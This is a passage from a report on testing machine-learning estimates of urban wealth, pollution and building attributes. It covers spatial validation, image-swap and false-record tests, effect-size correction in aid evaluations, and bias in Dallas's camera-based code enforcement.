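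*CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark for different ways of representing urban places as numbers, ran the same tasks with random splits and with blocks of a city held out for testing. Random splits often raised the scores and sometimes changed the ranking of the models. A city that picked a supplier by its score on a random split might therefore pick the wrong one.

Small blocks solve only part of the problem, because a held-out block can border several training blocks. *Urban functional knowledge transfer through global representations amid uneven data* (2026) keeps whole 1-kilometre squares out of training, and for this reason describes its test as one of "local spatial interpolation". *A Proxy Consistency Loss for Grounded Fusion* (2026) uses a checkerboard for air-quality monitors, training on alternate squares and testing on the rest. The researchers can enlarge the squares to move the two sets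 further apart.

*Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2021) compared stricter ways of testing models in 56 countries. In one, the model is trained on the places nearest to a random point in a country and tested on those furthest away. Another leaves an entire country out of the training data. According to the paper, random splits, the most common method in earlier work, can substantially overestimate performance.

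Blocking guards against a model memorising places, but even the strictest blocking can miss a wealth proxy that works equally well across the city. In the invented city A at the start of the report, pollution and wealth correlated at −0.6. If that relationship is the same in every part of the city, a model that relies only on wealth will have an R² of 0.36 on blocks kept out of training, the same as on a random split.

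### What neighbouring values already give

Cities usually already have last year's statistics, registers of their own assets and observations from nearby streets. In *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place*, Tan (2026) tested whether photographs improve on such data for seven attributes, using three small vision-language models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash. Each model predicted the attribute from images alone, and Tan compared the results with the best simple prediction that used no image, such as the median of the five nearest known values.

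| Attribute | Places | Measure | Best non-image source | Images alone (three models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage, Beijing | 300 | Balanced accuracy | Nearby road frames: 72.3% | 50.4%–54.7% |
| Curb ramps, Seattle | 300 | Accuracy | City register: 78.0% | 52.7%–76.0% |
| Floors, buildings of 1–4 | 150 | Within one floor | Nearby buildings: 59.3% | 86.0%–92.0% |
| Floors, buildings of 5–14 | 149 | Within one floor | Nearby buildings: 43%–44% | 40.3%–64.2% |
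| Floors, buildings of 15 or more | 149 | Within one floor | Nearby buildings: 17%–18% | 3.4%–21.5% |
| Building type | 97 | Accuracy | Commonest type: 58.8% | 72.2%–77.3% |
| Building function, New York | 200 | Accuracy | Nearby buildings: 56.0% | 59.0%–63.0% |
| Population, 11 cities | 150 | Average error | Neighbouring statistics: 1.78 | 2.03–2.65 |
| House price, New York and Chicago | 120 | Average error | Neighbouring statistics: 0.17–0.24 | 2.08–2.97 |

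The images worked best for visible attributes, such as building type or the height of a low building. They worked less well for population and house price, the two attributes closest to the subject of this report.

The population and house-price tasks come from Liu and colleagues' CityLens benchmark. Each place has a score from 0.0 to 9.9, which Tan found to be its percentile rank, so one point is ten percentile points. For population, the neighbours' median missed the score by 1.78 points on average, and the image models missed it by 2.03 to 2.65. These errors are all large. If the sampled areas were spread evenly over the scale, always answering 5 would give an error of about 2.5, and the weakest image model did no better than that. The difference between the strongest image model, Qwen, and the neighbours' median could be chance. The image models also had a satellite picture of each area,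 so the result is less specific to street photographs.

The large house-price gap comes mostly from the labels. CityLens assigns each American census tract the average house price of its ZIP code, so tracts in the same ZIP code have the same price. In Tan's sample, 68% of tracts had exactly the same price as at least one of their five nearest neighbours, and 46% had exactly the same price as the median of those neighbours. Tan concludes that the comparison cannot show whether images capture price differences within a ZIP code. Testing that would require prices for individual tracts or houses.

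CityLens includes no baseline of this kind. It compares general vision-language models with one another and with two specialised image models. The better specialised model, UrbanVLP, had an average R² of 0.42 across the 11 indicators, and the best general model averaged 0.34. On house prices, UrbanVLP reached 0.56 and no general model passed 0.25. Some of that 0.56 may come from recognising areas, because of the ZIP-code labels. Liu and colleagues started with 28 indicators and dropped those that a person couldn't reasonably infer from pictures, such as miles travelled on a working weekday. Crime and mental health, on which scores were low, passed this screening.

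A baseline comparison tests the image and the model together, so a weak model can make a useful image look worthless. Road damage is visible, but the three models detected only 5% to 24% of it, while a baseline using nearby frames identified 55%. A detector trained to find cracks might well beat that baseline. Tan chose small models to keep so many repeated runs practical and did not test the much stronger models available in 2026. A better model could easily change the rankings for road damage, curb ramps and tall buildings, but it would still have to infer population, which no street photograph shows directly.

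Simple baselines sometimes do worse than full models. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues' full models identified 83% of the places in the poorest quarter by their census index. Ranking places by night-time brightness identified 45%, and ranking them by population density did worse than chance.

Tan's floor-count results also support using photographs where records are sparse. When the nearest building with a known height was within 100 metres, image-based predictions beat neighbour-based ones by about five percentage points. Beyond 400 metres, the advantage was more than 30 points. After adjusting for city, building height, camera distance and year, each doubling of the distance added 5.7 points to the advantage (95% interval 1.4 to 10.0). In a second version with a conventional network, geographically blocked splits widened the advantage from about 12 points to 21. Blocking lowered both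 scores but lowered the neighbour-based one more, so a fair test can strengthen the case for images if the baseline is tested the same way.

In another check worth copying, Tan asked the models to estimate each building's distance from the nearest hospital, which a photograph of a façade does not show. The models were right 20.4% of the time when given images and 22.4% when given coordinates. For floor count, building type and construction decade, they were 30 to 37 percentage points more accurate with images than with coordinates. If they had also been more accurate with images on hospital distance, that would have suggested they were recognising the place.

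Few researchers make such comparisons. Tan reviewed 33 open-access studies, published since 2020, that predict facts about buildings from street images. Seventeen reported any baseline, and only four used spatial cross-validation. None reported a prediction based only on location or neighbouring labels. Only one person coded the studies. Some studies of pollution have made more careful comparisons, such as the one with traffic data in Amsterdam.

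### Swapped photographs and false records

Beating a baseline doesn't show where a prediction came from, particularly when a model receives text along with the image. Tan therefore replaced each photograph with one from another place, kept the rest of the prompt the same, and measured how many percentage points accuracy fell.

| Attribute | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
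| Building type | 58.8 | 67.0 | 64.9 |
| Floor count | 35.3 | 45.6 | 37.4 |
| Building function | 16.5 | 18.5 | 25.0 |
| Curb ramps | 46.7 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Road damage | 0.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Population | −3.3 | 3.4 | 20.5 |
| House price | −0.8 | 20.0 (10 tracts only) | 8.3 |

All three models clearly relied on the photograph for building type and floor count. When it was replaced, their answers usually moved towards the building in the new picture. For population, the replacement images came from a different city while the prompt still named the original one, and only Qwen's accuracy clearly fell. Tan suggests that the other two models relied more on the city's name than on the pictures.

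That reading is plausible, but accuracy is an imprecise measure of whether a model uses the image. A model that was already wrong can change its answer completely after the swap without becoming less accurate. GPT-4o-mini's population estimates were only about as good as a constant before the swap, so it had little accuracy to lose. Measuring how much each prediction changed would distinguish a model that ignores the image from one that uses it badly.

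A swap also changes everything in the picture at once. If a pollution estimate falls when a photograph of a rich street replaces one of a poor street, the cause could be the housing, the traffic or the trees. A tester could narrow down the cause by swapping only photographs of streets with the same road width and traffic count but different incomes, though other differences would remain. Nobody seems to have tried this with a pollution model.

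Tan's last experiment added a false record to the prompt, written in the style of an official register, and predictions usually moved towards it. When the record listed a road as recently resurfaced with no reported damage, GPT-4o-mini followed it for almost every road and Qwen for 42%. When it listed the wrong number of floors, 87% to 99% of predictions came within one floor of the false figure. Gemini and Qwen followed the record most often for tall buildings, whose roofs tend to be outside the picture, while GPT-4o-mini followed it for buildings of every height.

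Labels can also depend on information the model received alongside the image. OpenFACADES, a public dataset of building descriptions, contains floor counts from a vision-language model that had received both the photograph and the value recorded in OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map. Those counts fell in the right band for 97% of buildings with 16 or more floors, compared with 47% for Tan's models when they had only the photograph. The dataset's accuracy on tall buildings most likely came from the map. Likewise, if an agency puts last year's poverty rate in the prompt, a close match between the model's estimate and this year's rate will be almost no evidence of what the model inferred from the street image.

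### House-price models moved between cities

Most researchers treat a model's failure in a new city as a defect. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferred Bias Uncovers the Balance*, treated it as a measurement. They trained a separate network to estimate house prices from Google Street View images in each of ten American cities, then ran each city's images through the other cities' networks. For Boston and Detroit, the quantity of interest is

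transferred bias = Detroit's model on Boston's images − Boston's model on Boston's images

Because both terms use the same photographs, Hou and colleagues attribute the difference to the two cities' "socioeconomic environments", meaning how each housing market prices a given appearance.

On the maps, Boston's prices are highest downtown, while Detroit's are higher in the suburbs. When the team ran Boston's photographs through Detroit's model, the predicted prices followed Detroit's pattern, with higher prices in the suburbs than in the centre. This is a real counterpart to the invented example of two cities with opposite links between wealth and pollution. Detroit's model had apparently learned that downtown-looking streets are cheap, which is badly wrong in Boston.

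The city-level results are harder to trust. Each model gives probabilities for ten price bands, and the predicted price is the average of the bands' prices, weighted by those probabilities. If the team used Detroit's band prices with Detroit's model, as seems likely, that model could never predict a price above that of Detroit's top band. Models for cheap cities would then appear to undervalue expensive cities because of this cap, whatever the images showed. The rankings also depend on the city chosen for comparison. Denver and Madison came out as similar, yet San Jose ranked sixth of the ten under Denver's model and third under Madison's. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness in interpretability.

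Before training the price models, they trained another network to identify which ZIP-code area each photograph came from, and kept only the photographs it placed correctly. They did this to select typical views, but it left them with the photographs whose locations were easiest to identify. A price model could therefore do well by recognising the area and reproducing its average price. The models' top two guesses included the right price band about 90% of the time, and the filter may explain much of that accuracy.

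Research in Amsterdam suggests this is a real risk. Alpherts, Ghebreab and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptive Visual Urban Analytics is Not (Yet) Suitable for Municipalities*, looked for visual patterns that distinguish expensive streets from cheap ones. One method grouped similar-looking patches from thousands of photographs, and most of the groups it found came from a single neighbourhood. Because Amsterdam's prices vary by district, a pattern that identifies the neighbourhood also predicts the price. Groups of parked cars differed mainly in the angle at which the cars were parked, although they had at first seemed to separate expensive cars from cheap ones.

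A model that recognises neighbourhoods by features such as Amsterdam's gables or Boston's brick will fail in a new city that has neither, whatever the local housing market is like. A poor transfer score is therefore a reason for an agency not to use the model elsewhere but, as with the pollution networks, it doesn't show why the model failed.

### Edited streets

Image-editing software can now change one feature of a street image and leave the rest mostly unchanged. An early example, *Explaining holistic image regressors and classifiers in urban analytics with plausible counterfactuals* (Law, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2023), used generated images to explain the predictions of urban image models. *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception* (Tang and Law, 2026) focuses on specific changes to individual scenes.

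Tang and Law took ten street scenes from each of Amsterdam, Abuja, San Francisco, Santiago and Singapore. For every scene, a vision-language model proposed five small changes, such as removing litter or repainting a crosswalk. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, made up to five attempts at each change. GPT-5.4, another vision-language model, then checked whether each result still showed the same place, kept the change local, looked realistic and matched the request. Of 250 proposed edits, 177 passed. Tang and Law then used a network trained on Place Pulse votes to rate the safety of the original and edited scenes from 0 to 10.

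| Edit | Valid edits | Average change in safety score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repainting a crosswalk | 15 | +0.77 | 0.26 to 1.26 |
| Adding greenery | 32 | +0.65 | 0.24 to 1.07 |
| Repainting lane markings | 30 | +0.49 | 0.05 to 0.93 |
| Cleaning surfaces | 38 | +0.35 | 0.03 to 0.68 |
| Removing litter | 25 | +0.30 | −0.13 to 0.74 |
| Repairing lights | 8 | −0.23 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| Pruning trees | 14 | −0.25 | −0.95 to 0.45 |

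The 177 edits raised the score by an average of 0.37. The average change was +0.74 in Santiago and +0.70 in San Francisco, but close to zero in Singapore and slightly negative in Abuja. Neither better lighting nor clear sightlines raised the score, although both are standard advice for making streets feel safe. Tang and Law suspect that the network has learned something closer to "more green = safer".

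No people rated the edited streets, so the study can't show that residents would feel safer after the change, as Tang and Law state. That doesn't matter for an audit of the network, because a network uses a cue if changing the cue changes its score, whatever people think of the street. A more serious problem for an audit is that another AI model judged whether the edits were valid. Its instructions allowed slight shifts in colour tone and texture, which could change the score by themselves.

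The editing software may have affected scores partly by making pictures look cleaner overall, which would explain why nearly every kind of tidying raised the average score. Individual edits also lowered the score by as much as 3.6 points and raised it by as much as 3.8 on a ten-point scale, which is a lot for a small local repair. Tang and Law describe no placebo, such as an edit made with the same software that changes only something irrelevant. Subtracting the placebo's effect would give a better estimate of what the litter or the crosswalk contributed.

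Of the 73 rejected edits, 45 had no change that the checker could see at the target, and 25 had changes elsewhere in the picture. One attempt to repaint a worn crosswalk put a new one in the foreground instead. Another edit, meant to make a shop window more transparent, turned it black. Only 30% of lighting repairs passed.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, removed all the people and vehicles from 720 street scenes in Dongguan, a city in southern China, and asked 40 students and staff, mostly in geographic information science, to rate both versions on five-point scales. Each person saw the two versions at least three days apart. The average score for vibrancy fell from 2.93 to 2.56. Perceived wealth barely changed, from 2.93 to 2.84, and perceived safety rose from 2.79 to 2.89.

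For wealth, 98 of the 720 scenes showed a significant difference between versions. Wei and colleagues used a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), at which chance alone would produce about 72 such differences. Still, 74 of the 98 were decreases, so traffic and passers-by probably make some streets look a little richer.

That study tested people, but its image pairs would also be useful for testing networks. If removing the vehicles hardly changes how wealthy a street looks to people but sharply lowers a network's wealth score, the network depends on vehicles much more than people do. The test wouldn't show whether expensive cars affect the score more than cheap ones, because Wei and colleagues removed all the vehicles.

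### Why wealth is hard to edit alone

An image editor can delete litter, but the signs of wealth are spread over the whole street. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) formalizes this difficulty. Changing one factor while holding all the others fixed makes sense only if that factor doesn't cause the others. Household wealth causes nearly all the visible signs of it, so an edit that made a street richer and left everything else alone would change almost nothing in the image.

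The alternative is to change everything in the image that extra wealth would change, but a realistic richer street could have cleaner air. Its residents may own newer or electric cars, or have through traffic diverted from their street. A lower pollution estimate would then be correct, and the tester couldn't tell whether it reflected these differences or just a learned association between nice houses and clean air.

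In practice, researchers can edit particular signs of wealth that have little or no effect on the outcome the model estimates. For pollution, they might add fresh paint or a smarter front door, or replace a cheap petrol car with an expensive one that has similar emissions. If the pollution estimate fell after such edits, that would be direct evidence that the model used a wealth cue.

Finding no effect would prove less. In the earlier example, where ten details shared the weight on wealth, changing one by a standard deviation moves the prediction by only about 0.04, which noise from the editing software could easily hide. Changing all ten moves it by 0.37. Testers should therefore try edits in combination as well as one at a time. Tang and Law compared only single edits with the original.

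Image-editing software trained on ordinary photographs, where expensive houses mostly appear beside trees, may add a tree when it makes a house look more expensive. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a way to detect such unintended changes in pictures of people. The researchers altered only the face in a real photograph, then asked vision-language models to guess the person's salary and education. They had each new image labelled as smiling, neutral or serious to check that the edit had not also changed the person's expression.

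The equivalent for a street is to count the cars, trees and lorries before and after each edit and discard any pair in which the counts differ. People who don't know the purpose of the test could then rate how wealthy each version looks, to confirm that the edit worked. For comparison, the tester would also add lorries to some of the same scenes. If fresh paint changed the pollution estimate as much as a row of lorries did, the city would have good reason not to use that map to decide where to send inspectors.

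## What proxy errors do to aid, evaluation and enforcement

How much a wealth cue matters depends on how officials use the estimate. An aid programme must correctly rank places near its cut-off. An evaluation compares two groups of places, so an error of the same size in both cancels out, but an error in only one can make an ineffective policy appear to work. A housing-code inspector works from a list of addresses and never sees the houses that the software left off it.

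### Aid in Togo and Nigeria

Togo is the best-known case of a government using a satellite wealth map to hand out money. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it paid emergency cash through a programme called Novissi. To choose recipients in rural areas, it first used a map based on satellite images and survey data to identify the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, which are small administrative districts. It then used a second model, trained on phone surveys, to estimate how poor each person in those cantons was from their mobile phone records.

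In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) counted exclusion errors, meaning people poor enough to qualify who would miss out. The phone-based method made 4% to 21% fewer of these errors than the geographic options Togo's government had considered, but 9% to 35% more than methods that require a full register of households. The second comparison was hypothetical because Togo had no such register.

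These figures are better evidence for the phone data than for the satellite map. The geographic options, like the map, chose people by where they lived, so the gain came from telling neighbours apart, which a map with one value per canton can't do.

If the map wrongly leaves a canton off the list, the phone step cannot correct the error. Suppose 1,000 people qualify for aid and 500 of them live in listed cantons. A phone model that identifies 60% of those 500 reaches 300 people. Improving it to 80% raises the total to 400, but the 500 people outside the listed cantons still get nothing. If a new highway makes a poor canton look richer and pushes it off the list, nobody there gets aid, whatever their phone records show. Wrongly including a canton is less serious, because the phone model can still screen out its better-off residents. A household survey in cantons just above and just below the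 cut-off would show how often the map misclassifies them.

Nigeria used satellite images for the harder task of finding poor wards within cities. In 2021 its government announced a register of the urban poor that relied on satellite data and machine learning to choose the wards, whose residents could then sign up by mobile phone. In the ten-country study described earlier, the wealth map for Nigeria ranked places less accurately within urban areas than within rural ones. Accuracy figures from a rural programme in Togo are therefore weak evidence of how well the Nigerian register chose its wards.

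### Measuring what a programme achieved

Household surveys before and after a programme are expensive, so evaluators are tempted to use a wealth map instead and compare predicted wealth in villages that took part with that in villages that didn't. If a lottery decided which villages took part, the difference should be the programme's effect, but shrinkage makes it too small.

Suppose a programme raises village wealth by 0.20 standard deviations, and the model's predictions move by only 0.6 for each unit of true wealth. The measured gain is

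0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12

so the programme looks 40% less effective than it was. A slope of 0.6 isn't unusually bad. Call the slope *k*, and suppose the model is right on average at every level, so that places it scores at 40 have a true average of 40. Then

*k* = variance of the predictions ÷ variance of the true values = R²

A map with an R² of 0.63, like Tempov's across Africa, would reduce the gain from 0.20 to about 0.13. A map with an R² of 0.75 would reduce it to 0.15.

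*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* proposes a repair under the slogan "one map, many trials". The team that makes the map compares its predictions with surveyed wealth in places kept out of training and fits a line:

prediction = *k* × true wealth + *m* + error

Anyone who later uses the map subtracts *m* and divides by *k*. In the example, 0.12 ÷ 0.6 recovers the true gain of 0.20. The paper also offers a nonlinear version, Tweedie's correction, which moves each prediction towards more common values, by an amount that depends on how noisy the predictions are, and then divides by *k*. In tests with African survey data, both corrections did as well as or better than methods that need retraining or new surveys.

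Now suppose the programme also builds roads, and the model treats a new road as a sign of wealth worth 0.15. The measured gain becomes

0.12 + 0.15 = 0.27

which is higher than the truth. The correction makes matters worse, because it also divides the road's contribution by 0.6. The table shows this and three other cases.

| What the programme did | True gain | Measured gain | After dividing by 0.6 |
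|---|---|---|---|
| Raised wealth, built nothing | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Raised wealth and built roads | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Built roads that made nobody richer | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Raised wealth in ways no satellite can see | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Tweedie's correction has the same problem. Its adjustments to individual predictions cancel out over a whole group, so the average gain is again 0.45. Both versions assume that the leftover error is unrelated to which villages took part, which is false here because the programme built roads.

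The map's makers can estimate the slope *k* once and publish it, because it is a property of the map. But the 0.15 depends on the programme, and would be different for one that built clinics or paid school fees. The makers can't correct for it in advance if they don't know what the map will be used to evaluate.

The case in the last row of the table could also occur in practice. The invented model described earlier, which recognised only town and country, has a *k* of 0.67, but it would measure zero gain in any village that stays a village, and no division can turn that zero into the true gain.

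Prediction-powered inference, an existing method that the paper uses for comparison, can handle both errors. It requires a survey of some places in the trial itself:

corrected average = average prediction − average of (prediction − surveyed value)

An evaluator applies this correction separately to the villages that took part and to those that didn't. In the road-building example, the survey would show that the map overstated the gain by 0.07, so the corrected gain would be 0.20 rather than 0.27. The paper objects that such data come from surveys costing millions of dollars, and that cuts at USAID, the American aid agency, make new ones unlikely. This is a good reason not to wait for another continental survey, but a weaker one against visiting a random sample of villages in one programme. A small sample will, however, leave a wide margin of error.

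### Electricity in Uganda

In *Using machine learning to assess the livelihood impact of electricity access*, Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues (2022) used satellite estimates of wealth to study the spread of the power grid in Uganda. They found that grid access raised the asset wealth of rural villages by up to 0.15 standard deviations and more than doubled its growth compared with unconnected villages.

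They dealt with shrinkage during training. According to *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, their method sorts places into fifths by true wealth and adds a penalty to the squared error:

training loss = mean squared error + λ × (largest average error in any fifth)²

The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Whichever fifth has the largest average error then pulls the model back.

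However, the penalty groups places by wealth, not by whether they have electricity. A model could be right on average in every wealth fifth and still overestimate the wealth of connected villages and underestimate that of unconnected ones. Electrification is also hard to evaluate with satellite images because it changes what they record. Night images would show which villages are connected, because those villages light up. Daytime images reduce this problem, but they can still show the roads that power lines tend to follow and the new roofs and shops that a line may bring.

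Some of those changes are real gains in wealth, so removing every visible trace of electricity would remove too much. But if the model overestimates the wealth of connected villages by just 0.05, a third of the estimated 0.15 is error. And if the wealth index used as the label counts a power connection as an asset, connecting a village raises its wealth by definition. Surveying household assets other than electricity in a sample of connected and unconnected villages would show how much of the estimate is real.

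### Redlining in Phoenix

In the 1930s a US federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded neighbourhoods for mortgage risk. It marked many neighbourhoods with minority residents red, for "hazardous", and lenders withheld credit from them for decades. In *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence*, Howell, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a vision-language model could recover the lasting effects of this redlining from street photographs alone.

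The study used 19,480 Street View images of 1,145 census block groups in metropolitan Phoenix. GPT-4o first described the visible features of each image, such as housing type, façade condition, infrastructure quality and vegetation. A second prompt turned the description into estimates of the share of households in poverty and the share of tree cover. The team ran this process five times per image and averaged the results. For comparison, they used an older network that labels every pixel, along with official census poverty figures and Google's tree cover data. Few Phoenix neighbourhoods had received better grades in the 1930s, so the team added similar ungraded areas to the comparison groups.

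| Source of the poverty figures | Extra poverty in redlined areas (standard deviations) | 95% interval | R² against census poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.64 | 0.56 to 0.72 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Pixel-labelling network | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.35 | 0.29 |

GPT-4o performed well here, but a city that relied on the older network's low figure would put the lasting damage from redlining at about a third of its true size. Demographic data from public records explained 56% of the variation in poverty on its own, and adding GPT-4o's estimates from the images raised that to 69%.

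Howell and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that such models are "policy-grade instruments" for measuring neighbourhoods. They tested one metropolitan area, and they treat the GPT-4o and census results as equivalent because a test found no significant difference between them. But a test can miss a real difference when the data are too noisy. To establish equivalence, they would have had to set the largest tolerable gap in advance, then show that the real gap was smaller.

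There is also a faint sign of the road-building problem. The team rescaled every measure to a standard deviation of 1, so error unrelated to redlining should multiply an effect by the correlation between the estimates and the truth. With an R² of 0.60, that correlation is 0.77, and the census figure of 0.64 should have appeared as about 0.50, but GPT-4o's figure was 0.58. GPT-4o may have overestimated poverty in redlined areas because old inner-city housing looks poor. But 0.50 is at the edge of the interval, and the census figures are survey estimates. If about 15% of their variation were sampling noise, that would explain the gap without any bias in GPT-4o.

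Using the method to track what a city does next is more worrying. Poverty, neglected façades and missing trees now go together because of differences that redlining left and that built up over ninety years, but a city programme can repair façades and plant trees in one summer without reducing poverty. As with the repainted façades at the start of the report, repairs to a redlined district would presumably lower GPT-4o's poverty estimate, since its first prompt covers façades and infrastructure, even if the residents were no better off or rising rents had pushed them out.

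### Trash trucks in Dallas

Dallas is the clearest current example of a city using street images to decide whom to contact. In December 2025 its council approved a three-year contract for about $2.6 million with the company City Detect. The company put 100 cameras on 50 brush and bulky-waste trucks, one facing each side of the street, and the city expects them to cover Dallas about every 30 days. According to the City of Dallas' *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology* (2025), the aim is to let inspectors go straight to the worst places instead of driving around to look for them.

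Software checks the photographs for possible breaches of the city's property code and gives each flagged property a "blight score" from 1 (least severe) to 4. City of Dallas slides from December 2025 list tyres, graffiti, high grass and boarded windows, which are easy to see and are themselves the offence. But the slides also list "Housing Condition", a much broader judgement that a model could easily base on signs of wealth. TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations* (2026) mentions a homeowner who got a score of 2 for the paint on a chimney.

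Dallas city staff review the photographs before anyone gets a letter. *Dallas AI blight score* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that staff can sort the photographs by severity, so the software influences which properties they look at first. At a briefing in August 2025, officials discussed sending officers to properties with scores of 3 or 4 and educational notices to the rest.

By early September 2026 the system had flagged more than 21,000 properties and the city had sent about 1,800 "courtesy notices". Brown (2026), in *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices*, reported for Fox 4 television on 18 September that the city had also issued 57 citations. Those citations went to 34 properties, and the city had opened about 300 further cases, according to Grace L. (2026), in *Dallas AI Cameras Trigger Code Citations And Concerns*. So fewer than two in every thousand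 flagged properties had received a citation.

City manager Kimberly Bizor Tolbert wrote that a courtesy notice "is not a warning or a violation". But one letter that the local station NBC 5 obtained included the words "violations identified" and mentioned possible citations if the owner did nothing.

NBC 5 also mapped the detections and found that most were in economically depressed parts of southern Dallas, according to Jalopnik's *Dallas Installed AI Cameras On Its Garbage Trucks That Photograph Every House* (2026). Residents feared that stricter enforcement would threaten the Bottom, a historic neighbourhood that began as a freedmen's town. City officials denied that this was the intent. NBC 5 also found that the citations fell disproportionately on homeowners who may not be able to afford repairs, according to Corning's *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target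 low-income neighborhoods* (2026).

Before the cameras went up, City of Dallas officials told the council in *Follow-Up Responses to November 17, 2025, Quality of Life, Arts and Culture* (2025) that City Detect trains its system on varied seasons, building styles and neighbourhoods to avoid "biased or inconsistent results". Varied training images are sensible, but they don't guarantee equal accuracy, and the memo gives no error rates for any neighbourhood. A model can also pick up a wealth cue without anyone wanting it to, so the denial of intent doesn't rule out bias.

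Councilmember Chad West proposed cutting the cameras' funding in September 2026, then set the proposal aside after the city manager agreed to a hearing in December. The city can end the contract at any time with ten days' notice and no penalty.

### The case for the cameras

Cities that don't use imagery usually wait for complaints, which have biases of their own. Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor, argues in Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces* (2026) that residents stop calling when a problem persists, so the city loses reports it relies on. A truck that photographs every street doesn't depend on those calls. The chief data officer of Dallas told Goldsmith that about 80% of owners fix a problem after a letter from the city, which would make an early letter better for most people than a late fine.

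Citations could cluster in poor districts even if the cameras were perfectly accurate. If 80% of some 3,700 recipients comply, about 740 don't, and their cases move on towards a citation. Some of them will be stubborn, but others won't have the money for a new porch.

Other cities are trying the same thing. Cleveland has worked with City Detect since August 2025 and surveyed about 158,000 parcels with one camera-equipped car. CBS News' *Rancho Cordova deploys AI cameras to find code violations across the city* (2026) reports that code officers in Rancho Cordova, California, drive with AI cameras on their vehicles. Fresno City Council's *A Presentation by Placemetry regarding using artificial intelligence to analyze street-level imagery* (2026) records a workshop on a similar tool, also in California.

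### What a cluster of flags can mean

The map of detections in Dallas is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the software relies on wealth. Traffic cameras produce similar patterns without assessing housing. Rochester, New York, ended its red-light camera programme in 2016 partly because motorists from low-income neighbourhoods got the most tickets, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. Camera locations, road design and driving patterns could all contribute to that disparity.

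Southern Dallas may also have more real violations. CBS News' *SMU Researchers Identify 62 Dallas Neighborhoods As 'Infrastructure Deserts'* reports that engineers at Southern Methodist University found that most of the neighbourhoods with very poor infrastructure were in the south of the city and home mainly to low-income Black and Hispanic residents. Owners with less money put off repairs, and people who dump rubbish may choose streets where they expect nobody to stop them.

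Counting flags can't show which explanation is correct, as an invented example illustrates. Two districts, South and North, have 1,000 houses each. In the first version, South has five times as many violations as North, and the software is equally accurate in both districts. In the second, the districts have the same number of violations, but the software is more likely to flag a house that looks poor.

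| | South, real difference | North, real difference | South, wealth cue | North, wealth cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses with a violation | 200 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Violations flagged | 160 | 32 | 90 | 38 |
| Sound houses flagged | 20 | 24 | 90 | 18 |
| **Total flags** | **180** | **56** | **180** | **56** |
| Violations expected in a random sample of 200 houses | 40 | 8 | 20 | 20 |

The totals are identical, so a map of the flags would look the same either way. Human review doesn't solve the problem. Even if reviewers threw out every mistaken flag, in the version with the wealth cue South would still get 90 notices and North 38, although both have 100 violations. Reviewers never see the 62 violations that the software missed in North.

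Kurrant's *Dallas to deploy AI enabled cameras on sanitation vehicles for code enforcement* reports that the cameras flagged more than 3,000 possible violations in a four-day trial, with about 95% accuracy. If that means 95% of the flags were correct, this figure too leaves out the violations the cameras missed.

Dallas could test whether its blight software makes different errors in richer and poorer districts by inspecting a random sample of addresses in both, whether or not the software had flagged them. The inspecting officers would not know the scores. They would need to visit soon after the camera truck passed, because grass grows and rubbish gets moved, and to judge only what the camera could have seen from the street. The city could then compare how often the software missed a real violation in each type of district, and how often it flagged a house without one. It could also check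 whether the same fault, such as grass of the same height, got the same blight score on rich and poor streets.

Unequal rates would show that the system treats the districts differently, but not why. Long front gardens and mature trees might hide broken windows in richer districts, so the software could miss them even if it used no wealth cue. To test whether it uses one, the city would need edited photographs like those described in the previous section, such as the same overgrown lawn in front of a well-kept house and a shabby one.

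The sample doesn't need to be large to reveal differences as big as the invented ones, though smaller gaps would take more visits. Cleveland's chief innovation officer estimated that its survey of 158,000 parcels would once have taken 40 officers six months, or about 660 parcels per officer each month. At that pace, one officer could inspect 200 houses in each of two districts in under three weeks.

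## Checks governments make before using these models

Inspecting a random sample of houses would take a city a few weeks, but none of the four sets of rules in the table clearly requires it. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest, though its main duties don't apply yet. In the United States, a White House memo binds federal agencies, and a Texas law binds cities as well as state agencies. New York City makes its agencies disclose the algorithms they use.

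| | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | US federal memo | Texas law and rules | New York City Local Law 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Public bodies and developers, from December 2027 | Federal agencies, since April 2026 | State agencies and cities, since March 2026 | City agencies, every year |
| Covers models that score places? | Mostly not | Yes, if the score is a main basis for a significant decision | The ethics code does, the risk assessment may not | Yes |
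| Requires a test for wealth proxies? | No, but requires checks for discriminatory bias | No, but requires an assessment of possible discrimination | No | No |
| Explanations or behavioural tests? | Some of each | Behavioural tests | Accuracy figures and a description of how the system decides | Neither |
| Must results be public? | A summary of the rights assessment, with exceptions | No | No | Only a list of tools |

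### The AI Act's new start date

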